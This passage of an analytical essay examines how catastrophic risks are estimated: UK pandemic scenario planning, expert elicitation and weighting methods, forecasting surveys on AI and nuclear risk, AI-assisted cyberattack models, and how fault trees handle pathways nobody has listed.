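Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach by telling the inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. The system was meant to identify useful capabilities and adapt them quickly in an emergency, and her team "did not realistically have the capacity" to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. Christopher Wormald, the most senior official in the health department, said officials had assumed the influenza scenario represented pandemics well enough. Others called COVID-19 a "black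 swan", an event that nobody could have foreseen.

Hammond's point about capacity is serious because the number of scenarios grows quickly. Three levels of severity, five routes of transmission, and spread with or without symptoms give thirty scenarios. But planners need only the ones that would change what they build. Planning for one more, a new respiratory virus that reached pandemic scale without a vaccine or treatment, would have exposed the lack of mass testing and tracing.

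Planners could have chosen that scenario at the time, although it is easier to pick in hindsight. The World Health Organization's 2018 list of research priorities included SARS, MERS and "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen. Hallett therefore rejects the black swan defence and calls the missing scenario a "fundamental error". According to The Independent, the former prime minister David Cameron, whose government published the 2011 strategy, also conceded that it was a "mistake" not to consider different types of disease. Hallett accepts that nobody could expect the UK to be fully prepared for an unknown pathogen on this scale. A better set of scenarios would still not solve the harder problem of dangers that nobody has listed.

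### What the government changed

Hallett's third recommendation is that the UK's governments stop relying on "single reasonable worst-case scenarios" and assess "a wider range of scenarios representative of the different risks", including the variation within each kind of risk. Assessments should also cover prevention, the combined effects of several risks, long-term dangers, the impact on vulnerable people and the country's actual capacity to respond.

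The government had already included more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases in its 2022 assessment and added an analysis of linked risks in 2023. In its formal reply, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not depend on one scenario. It reported that departments now had to generate several scenarios when assessing a risk, and promised to make the alternatives more prominent and to state the assumptions about countermeasures in each assessment. Officials now update risk assessments several times a year. The UK Health Security Agency, which took over much of Public Health England's work, has begun a separate assessment of health hazards that includes scenarios in which countermeasures work.

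But the government kept the reasonable worst case as its benchmark for "generic response capabilities", meaning those it could use in many kinds of emergency. This is sensible for hospital beds or emergency staff, because a country with enough for a severe disaster usually has enough for a milder one. It works poorly for contact tracing, whose value depends on how a disease spreads and whether people can still contain it. If planners consider only a severe pandemic that can't be contained, tracing looks worthless, even though it might save many people in a different pandemic.

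The government also promised to try assessing risks by how prepared the country is for them instead of how likely they are. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (July 2025) reported that work on the trial had begun with the Royal Academy of Engineering. A review of the main method, due to start in late 2025, would consider how to give alternative scenarios more prominence. The Cabinet Office had also set up panels of outside experts to challenge the assumptions behind the assessments.

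The health department planned to publish a new pandemic strategy in autumn 2025, after including early findings from PEGASUS, a national pandemic exercise. Its response plans would be organised by route of transmission instead of by disease, starting with respiratory infections. This would put influenza and coronaviruses in the same plan and remove the division that COVID-19 fell into. The respiratory plan would still need to cover both diseases that spread before symptoms appear and those that do not.

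In November 2025 the inquiry published its second report, on the government's decisions during the pandemic. Its first lesson was again that planning "must anticipate multiple scenarios" (East Devon Watch, *Covid Inquiry*, 2025). In reply, the UK Government pointed to its Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 and to changes it had already made to its crisis structures.

The government now assesses acute risks separately from chronic ones, which are lasting problems, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, that gradually weaken the economy, society or national security. In July 2025 it published an analysis of 26 chronic risks. The 2023 National Risk Register treated AI as a chronic risk and did not give it an acute scenario with its own likelihood and death toll. That suits harms that build up slowly, such as a rise in disinformation, but it left planners without a scenario for a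 sudden disaster caused by an AI system.

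## Where do the numbers come from when there are no data?

No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear weapon, so there are no past cases to count, as there are for NORAD's false alarms and laboratory infections. For their 2013 model of mistaken launches, Barrett and colleagues therefore took the rate of nuclear terrorism from a survey by a US senator. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports that he sent questionnaires to 132 security experts whose opinions he valued and received 85 replies. Seventy-nine people estimated the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, with a median of 20 percent and a mean of 29.2 percent.

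### From opinions to a yearly rate

Lugar's charts group the answers into bins, such as 10 to 19 percent. Each run of the 2013 model draws one bin, and the bins that more experts chose come up more often. The most popular bin, which the model treats as a 5 percent chance in ten years, comes up in 23 percent of runs. The model then converts the ten-year probability p into a yearly rate:

r = −ln(1 − p) / 10

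A 5 percent chance becomes 0.005 attacks a year, and the median answer of 20 percent becomes 0.022. Four of the 79 respondents were certain of an attack, which would make the rate infinite. Barrett and colleagues therefore replaced 100 percent with 99 percent, which gives 0.46 attacks a year. Those four answers add 0.023 to the average rate, about as much as the median respondent's estimate. If Barrett and colleagues had used 99.9 percent, the four answers would have added 0.035.

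The model also multiplies the result by 0.79, because 79 percent of respondents told Lugar that terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out a nuclear attack. But that is the share of respondents who held this view, not the probability that the attackers would be terrorists. If the majority thought terrorists barely more likely than a government and everyone else ruled terrorists out, the average probability respondents gave to terrorists would be about 40 percent. If the majority were certain it would be terrorists and the rest thought the odds nearly even, the average would be about 90 percent. Neither problem affects the model's headline figure much, since terrorism contributes so little to it.

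Barrett and colleagues suspected that the survey overstated what its respondents believed. They blamed its "apparent design" for two biases: anchoring, in which people stay too close to a number they have already seen, and range equalising, in which people spread their answers across whatever scale a form offers. Of the twelve bins in Lugar's charts, ten are for answers of 10 percent or more. If respondents had to choose one of these bins, someone who thought the risk was one in a thousand would have had only two bins below 10 percent to choose from, and the form would have made higher answers seem normal.

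However, the bins may have been used only to chart the answers. The printed question asks for a probability "expressed as a percentage", and Lugar describes answers more precise than the bins, including three that put the risk of a biological attack below 4 percent. If respondents wrote down their own numbers, the bins cannot explain the high estimates.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. An appendix by Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal columnist who argued that arms experts naturally overstate risk because doing so makes their expertise more valuable. Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, notes an odd peak in the answers between 50 and 59 percent. People sometimes say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea, but the survey didn't record anyone's reasoning, so nobody can check whether that explains the peak.

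Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, report that none of the attacks in Lugar's survey had happened since. This is weaker evidence of exaggeration than it seems, because Lugar put the combined ten-year risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack as high as 70 percent, which still leaves a 30 percent chance of no attack.

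Lugar also asked how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons within ten years, and the answers provide a better test. Of the 77 people who answered, 69 predicted two or more. Only North Korea, which first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, could count as a new nuclear state.

Lugar warned that he had not carried out a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found that most documents citing the survey ignored the warning. One news story reported his 70 percent figure, which covered all four kinds of attack, as the chance of nuclear terrorism alone.

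### Asking more carefully

Booker argues in *Elicited Expert Knowledge* that a postal questionnaire is close to the worst way to collect such estimates, because the analyst cannot ask people what they meant. She recommends interviews, ideally with one interviewer who knows the subject and another who knows how to question experts. She also warns that the ranges people are 90 percent sure contain the answer are often two or three times too narrow. For very rare events, people can hardly tell one in a million from one in ten million. She would therefore ask for odds or rankings unless the experts are used to probabilities. Odds convert easily into probabilities, but a ranking cannot go into a fault tree without further assumptions.

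Delphi studies are a common way to collect estimates from a group. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s and used it in an early study to estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity helps experts change their minds and makes it harder for a senior colleague to dominate. The answers usually move closer together, but they may not become more accurate, because experts may change their answers to avoid being the outlier rather than because they have heard a good argument.

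Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method for deciding which experts' answers should count for more. Each expert answers the questions of interest, along with test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the expert does not. For example, an engineer might estimate how many pumps of a certain type failed last year. For each quantity, the expert gives a median and a range, with a 5 percent chance that the true value lies below the range and the same chance that it lies above.

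In this invented example, two experts each answer ten test questions.

| Where the true value fell | Expected if well calibrated | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the range | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| In the range, below the median | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| In the range, above the median | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Above the range | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Cooke measures how far the observed shares s are from the expected shares p with

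D = 2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

where N is the number of test questions. The calibration score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would get a D at least this large through bad luck. Expert A's D is 0.9, which gives a score of 0.83. Expert B's is 6.2, which gives 0.10.

Calibration alone would reward people for giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score for how informative the ranges are. Suppose B's ranges are narrower and get twice A's score for informativeness. The products are 0.83 × 1 for A and 0.10 × 2 for B, so A gets about 80 percent of the weight and B about 20 percent. If A puts the chance of a disaster at 2 percent and B puts it at 20 percent, a simple average is 11 percent, while the 80/20 weights give 5.6 percent. The full method also sets a cut-off for calibration and gives no weight to anyone below it.

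With ten questions, luck matters a great deal. If one of the values above B's range had instead fallen in the upper half of that range, B's weight would have been 43 percent and the combined estimate almost 10 percent.

Much of the early evidence that the weighting improves accuracy was circular, because analysts tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, raised this objection in 2008. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies, setting the weights with 80 percent of the test questions and checking them on the rest. The weighted combinations beat simple averages in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

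This is good evidence that the weights improve scores on Cooke's combined measure. But the gain came from narrower ranges, and the weighted combinations were somewhat less well calibrated than the simple averages. That may be a good trade for an engineer who needs a usable estimate of pump failures, but it is less attractive for catastrophes, where the main danger is that the true value lies outside every expert's range.

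### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, compares the forecasts of specialists with those of superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. Its recent work on AI is mostly about how fast the technology will advance. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

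The two groups' forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 also moved closer together. On a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. This may be due more to AI progress that both groups could see than to argument.

The experts disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A modeller who consulted only one expert would therefore miss about half the variation, even if that expert reported their uncertainty honestly.

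Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median expert put it at 5 percent, the median superforecaster at 1 percent, and a sample of the American public at 10 percent. The typical participant spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

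All three figures are lower than the 2013 fault tree's estimate. Its median of 0.9 percent a year for a mistaken American or Russian launch implies about a 17 percent chance over twenty years. A launch might kill fewer than ten million people, but the survey also covered deliberate wars and other countries. Either the tree's estimate is too high or most of these experts' estimates are too low, and the surveys cannot show which.

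For pandemics, the institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters in 2025 about the risk of a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most experts did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but when researchers ran the test, they found that a model already had.

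These studies followed a 2022 tournament on existential risk. The table shows the median estimates of the chance that each danger would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100.

| Cause | Experts on that danger | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 4 |
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 6 |

The gap is widest for AI, which has the shortest record. But three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the nuclear row includes only twelve experts. People who choose to study a danger may have been worried about it beforehand, which could explain part of the gap in every row.

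Months of argument in the tournament had changed few minds, so the institute tried again with a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the results. The concerned side, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Neither side moved much towards the other despite having plenty of time to clear up misunderstandings, which suggests that these were not the main problem.

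### Estimating how much AI helps attackers

An AI catastrophe is hard to estimate in one step. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) instead asked experts about the separate steps of a cyberattack. They built nine models, but human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one, which covered a ransomware attack on a small company. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

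The estimates depend on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for measuring what AI systems can do. The team chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two benchmarks. For each task, the experts imagined an attacker with an AI system that could solve that task and everything easier. They estimated the chance that this attacker would complete a given stage of the attack, assuming that the previous stage had succeeded. They also estimated quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors with five tasks for each. Every estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values.

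Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the procedure as a modified Delphi study. The experts answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and answered again. The link between benchmark and attack is probably the weakest. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, for example, so the experts had to guess at that ability from performance on technical puzzles.

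The team gave every expert equal weight, and each run of the simulation took all its numbers from one expert rather than averaging the experts' answers for each factor. Suppose one expert gives two stages a 10 percent chance each and another gives them 50 percent each. Averaging each stage first gives 30 percent per stage, and 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, for both. Keeping each expert's answers together gives 1 percent and 25 percent, which average 13 percent. The results differ because an expert who is pessimistic about one stage is often pessimistic about the next. Averaging each stage separately ignores this correlation, just as assuming that components fail independently ignores a power supply they share.

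Some answers were hard to make sense of. One expert's value for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without it. Another gave the same estimate whether the AI could solve the easiest task or the hardest. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' judgement. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

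Nine models need thousands of estimates, far more than the team could ask of volunteers, so the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. For the ransomware model, the team could compare the simulated experts' estimates with those of real experts. Their probabilities of success were close, differing by 6 percent on average and never by more than 15 percent, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower.

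These differences compound when the model multiplies its factors. If three quantities are each 70 percent lower, their product is 97 percent lower. In the full model, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. If the human experts were right, the eight other models may understate the risk considerably, because they rely on the simulated experts, with one human specialist checking for implausible values.

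The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the people's. This is weak evidence that the estimates were accurate, because all five simulated experts were the same language model with different instructions. The simulated experts sometimes predicted that an AI able to solve harder tasks would help less, which makes no sense if that AI can also solve the easier ones. Nobody knows the true values, so comparing the two groups shows only how closely the language model's estimates match those of nine people. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

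### Test questions for events that have never happened

Cooke's method needs questions with known answers that call on the same knowledge as the real question. These are easy to find for a pump, but for a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe, analysts have to ask about something that resembles the event, and experts who answer those questions well may not judge the event itself well.

General forecasting skill does not seem to be enough to produce reliable estimates. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear detonation over London in the following month. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that their answers ranged from 0.02 percent down to 0.000000005 percent, a factor of four million. At most one of these two extremes can be close to the truth, so a strong record on ordinary questions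 did not prevent an enormous error on this one.

Slow changes in world politics are a closer substitute. Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long range subjective probability*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move, some of which did not resolve until 2022. Specialists did better than other forecasters on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on borders. This is a reason to listen to specialists about which countries will acquire nuclear weapons, although Lugar's respondents show that even specialists can be badly wrong about this. Predicting which countries will use the weapons is a different skill.

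AI modellers can use milestones, which now arrive quickly. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. The superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

This early result suggests that both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve at such tasks. It is much weaker evidence about whether fast progress leads to catastrophe, because someone could predict every milestone correctly and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of the systems that reach them. The software milestone also can't show which group forecasts better, since experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same answer.

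The participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would most change their minds about catastrophe by 2100. They were trying to find a question that would settle their dispute, but one of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two sides, or one percentage point out of twenty.

Forecasters can also predict what other people will conclude. The AGI question, for example, is settled by the panel's future opinion. This guarantees an answer, but it can cause confusion. If 23 percent of a panel is certain to say that rapid progress has happened, the correct forecast of that share is 23 percent, even though there is no chance that a majority will say so. Critics found that the Forecasting Research Institute had misreported a question of this kind, and the institute corrected *Introducing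 LEAP*, the post that launched the panel. A panel can also be wrong about the world, and the best score still goes to the forecaster who best predicts its opinion.

Language models make it much easier to ask many test questions, since a person may tire after fifty estimates but a model can answer thousands. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a benchmark the institute already runs, which scores models on real events. The questions have to concern events after the model's training, or its training data may contain the answers. Analysts could then find out how often a simulated expert's ranges contain the true answer, at least for events that do happen.

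The outcomes of cybercrime are partly observable. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses hardly change, analysts can look for the error. The check is imperfect, since companies may hide attacks or improve their defences in response to the forecast. But it tests the quantities on which the human and simulated experts disagreed most, such as the number of attacks and the damage from each.

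## How should a model count the pathways nobody has thought of?

Better elicitation improves the probabilities in a model, but it doesn't account for pathways the model omits. A fault tree in effect gives those pathways a probability of zero. Risk analysts call uncertainty about what a model omits "completeness uncertainty".

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes known gaps in a risk model from unknown ones. Analysts may know, for example, that an earthquake can start fires in a reactor, but lack the resources to model them. They also tend to leave out ageing equipment and how the owner runs the plant, because there is no agreed way to model either.

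### What reactor analysts missed

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 reduced a huge number of possible accidents to a short list that accounted for most of the risk of a meltdown. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, asked whether the list was complete. They thought no tree could be mathematically complete. Analysts could only try to show that they had left out nothing significant, and the panel counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk.

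The panel was not convinced by the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had set fire to some cables while using a candle to look for air leaks, and the fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment. The operators improvised and kept the core cool. The panel considered the study's failure to allow for such improvisation a major reason why its estimates might be too high. Because a fault tree can leave out rescues as well as failures, Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they did conclude that its error ranges were too narrow.

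The study also examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump shutdown that made a certain kind of meltdown ten times less likely, but many of the 98 had no such shutdown.

The panel disagreed about how much risk the missing accidents might add. Some members argued that American reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years, long enough for important unlisted accidents to start showing up as near misses, and that none had, except perhaps at Browns Ferry. They concluded that the missing accidents might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten. Others had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that a fault tree could ever show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

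Supporters thought the panel had judged the study's estimates too harshly. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of four. But it also found that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, which supported the panel's main criticism.

The study's fault tree included the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island six months after the panel reported, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not acted on it. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission still paid too little attention to small leaks and human error in its research and rules.

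In 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima plant, a tsunami then flooded its backup generators, and three reactors melted down. The plant's tsunami defences were too low. An analysis that treats each reactor separately also misses the possibility that one wave disables several at once.

Both accidents came from dangers that people could have imagined, and so did the coronavirus pandemic for which the UK had no scenario. Modellers who worry about unknown pathways should therefore first check the pathways that they or their predecessors considered and dropped.

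### How regulators treat the gaps

When a reactor's model lacks something that a decision requires, Drouin and colleagues say the owner can extend the model, narrow the proposal so that the gap no longer matters, or show that the missing risk is too small to affect the decision. For example, an owner with no model of accidents during shutdown could narrow the proposal to avoid changing any equipment needed in those accidents.

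Some dangers are easy to rule out, such as an avalanche in a desert. For others, analysts can do a bounding analysis, which replaces a detailed model with pessimistic assumptions. They might assume that any fire in a room destroys everything in it and that the sprinklers never work. If the resulting risk is still tiny, they can leave the fire out of the model.

This method depends on what experts can imagine. The analysis has to cover the "worst credible outcome", and Drouin and colleagues define an outcome as credible if it has a sound technical basis and the relevant experts could believe it. If experts could not believe that a wave might be higher than Fukushima's defences, they would have calculated a limit that the real wave exceeded.

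The guidance gives no number for unknown gaps. It relies instead on safety margins, building a plant to withstand more than the calculations require. Drouin and colleagues also recommend monitoring plants and correcting problems as they appear. In August 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still listed this 2017 edition as its newest.

Monitoring works well for reactors because most surprises are small and the industry can learn from them. It is less reassuring when the first time a danger fully occurs could be a catastrophe, because analysts would have to learn everything from near misses, and an unknown pathway might not produce any.

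### Why "all other problems" gets too little

A simple remedy is to add a catch-all branch, labelled "other causes", for every pathway the modellers did not list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people estimate such a branch. They showed volunteers a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". They asked the volunteers to imagine 100 cases of a car failing to start and divide them among the branches.

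Other volunteers saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have grown by the amount the first group had given the three branches.

| Tree | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7.8% | |
| Without starting system, ignition and vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
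| Without battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

People whose diagram left out the battery mostly failed to think of it, although a flat battery is one of the most familiar reasons a car won't start. Experienced mechanics did better, but still gave the catch-all category only about half the share it should have had.

Errors of this size would matter in a risk model. If the listed pathways add up to a risk R and the catch-all accounts for a share s of the total risk, the total is R / (1 − s). A share of 14 percent raises the estimate by about a sixth, while the correct 46.8 percent would nearly double it.

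*Fault Trees* also reports that splitting one branch into two made its causes seem more important, while adding detail to the tree had little effect. The way a modeller draws a tree can therefore change the probabilities experts assign, even when the facts stay the same.

The volunteers in the experiment knew that the car had not started, so their shares had to add up to 100, and whatever they failed to give the catch-all went to the named branches. A catastrophe model has no such fixed total, because nobody knows the total probability of a nuclear war. If experts overlook a pathway to war, its probability may be left out of the total.

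Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the mistake. People may not think of causes that the tree doesn't show (availability). They may file a missing cause under a remaining branch (ambiguity), for example by counting a faulty starter motor as a battery problem, which would not change the total. Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Readers of an official risk assessment have even more reason to assume this than volunteers in an experiment.

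### Two lists of routes to nuclear war

Baum and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by listing every important route to nuclear war. They reviewed earlier studies and past incidents and arranged their findings into a tree with 14 scenarios.

| How it begins | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| A state faces a real threat and strikes first | Direct war, proxy war or crisis, each escalating either intentionally or inadvertently (6) |
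| A nuclear explosion is mistaken for an act of war | Unauthorised detonation, a weapon built by a non-state group, an accident at home, an accident abroad (4) |
| A false alarm looks like an attack | Military exercise, harmless event such as a research rocket, human error, technical fault (4) |

Baum and colleagues' record of 60 incidents contains 59 partial steps towards nuclear war and the Second World War, the only war in which a state has used nuclear weapons. They expect that they found a large share of the conventional wars and of the incidents involving the United States, which is relatively open about them, but a small share of those involving nuclear terrorism. Counting the incidents on each branch would therefore partly measure how easy they were to find, as with the animal viruses that scientists have studied most. Some incidents also belong on several branches. The Cuban Missile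 Crisis, for example, could have led to war by deliberate escalation, by accident or through a false alarm.

The tree has no branch for other causes. Baum and colleagues say that it covers "perhaps the entire range" of scenarios and that others can easily add more. Because they chose not to calculate a total, the missing branch has not yet distorted any estimate. But anyone who adds up probabilities for the 14 scenarios to get a total assumes that nothing else can start a nuclear war.

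The National Academies list seven classes of nuclear war scenario: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic, accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. They say that the list is not exhaustive, and that analysts will underestimate the risk unless they include every class they can envision.

Comparing the two lists reveals at least one gap in Baum and colleagues' tree. In a catalytic war, a third party provokes two others into fighting, for example by breaking into an American warning computer and inserting a fake Russian attack. In the tree, warning-system errors come from human mistakes or technical faults, so deliberate deception has no obvious place. A preventive war, in which a state attacks before a rival becomes too strong, fits the tree only if the rivalry already counts as a crisis.

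The seven broad classes are less likely to leave something out, but their probabilities are harder to estimate. NORAD's alarm counts are evidence about false alarms, but nobody has counts for "misinformed" wars in general. The classes also overlap, so adding their probabilities could count some wars twice.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A missing pathway is only one way for a risk estimate to fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider every kind of flaw at once. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The full probability is

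P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 percent. The case where the argument is sound contributes almost exactly one in a million to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and ten elevenths of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

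Ord and colleagues think one in 1,000 is an optimistic estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. One study they cite estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals. Ord and colleagues recommend asking separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly and whether the calculations are correct. If each has a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 3 percent chance of being flawed.

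Such mistakes have occurred in risk models too. Battelle's wrong formula for repeated bioterrorist attacks, for instance, got into an official assessment.

The argument is strongest against very small probability estimates. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk on the risks of particle colliders. The collisions may well be safe, but nobody can be that sure that an argument for their safety is sound. Fouchier's estimate of one escape with onward spread in 33 billion years has the same weakness. If there is a 1 percent chance that his reasoning is flawed, and the risk in that case is at the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, the yearly risk is about one in a million, or 33,000 times his figure.

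One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. That is true of tiny estimates, but by the same reasoning the correction can reduce large ones. Suppose a model estimates a 12 percent chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity. If there is a 20 percent chance that the model is flawed, and the risk would be 5 percent in that case, the overall estimate falls to 10.6 percent.

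P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails, is harder to estimate. In the one-in-a-million example, raising it from 1 percent to 10 percent raises the total risk from 11 to 101 in a million, and lowering it to 0.01 percent reduces the total to 1.1 in a million. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to know this number accurately. In practice, it is whatever someone would believe about the danger without the report. The formula therefore can't settle a dispute between people who start from different beliefs, but it can show when a low calculated risk should hardly reassure anyone.

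That is likely to be the case for AI. A developer might calculate that a new system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The theory behind that calculation would be much less mature than particle physics, so 10 percent seems a low estimate of the chance that it has a serious flaw. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is again 1 percent, the total risk is about one in 1,000, a thousand times the developer's figure.

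### Choosing a share for other causes

A catch-all pathway forces modellers to state how complete they think their list is. It also prevents them from exaggerating what a safeguard can do. If the listed pathways have a 4 percent risk and the catch-all has another 4 percent, a measure that halves every listed risk lowers the total by only a quarter.

The share assigned to unlisted pathways needs some basis other than experts' impression of a finished tree. Asking experts to list pathways before they see the tree might help, since the tree would not yet have narrowed their thinking. Incident data can also help, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If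 analysts sorted 200 AI incidents by cause and 20 causes appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next incident would have a new cause would be about 10 percent.

That figure would apply to ordinary incidents, but catastrophes may have different causes. It also holds only if the mix of causes stays the same, which is a reasonable assumption for a reactor that runs for decades with few changes. But a new AI system may have abilities its predecessor lacked, and each can create pathways that no earlier incident could have revealed.

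A catch-all for unlisted pathways is most useful when it makes up a small share of the total risk. If the risk from listed pathways is held fixed, raising the catch-all's share from 10 to 20 percent increases the total by an eighth, while raising it from 80 to 95 percent quadruples the total. If modellers of AI catastrophe think most of the risk comes from unlisted pathways, their estimate depends almost entirely on a guess about those pathways, though the detailed tree can still show which of the known ones to close first.

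### Independent models and lower bounds

Ord and colleagues prefer to support a conclusion with several independent arguments. If two such arguments both put a risk at one in a million, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk is 1 percent when every argument offered is flawed, the total risk is barely above one in a million with two arguments, compared with 11 in a million with one.

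But flaws can have common causes, just as failures can. If one flaw in ten affects both arguments, the chance that both fail rises to about one in 10,000, and the total to about two in a million. This would still be much better than relying on one argument.

Separate models of AI risk may get their estimates from the same source. Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks, but eight of them relied on estimates from the same language model. Using several models covers more kinds of attack than using one, but gives little protection against a mistake in the shared estimates. A more independent check would use different evidence, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, such evidence exists only for the early steps.

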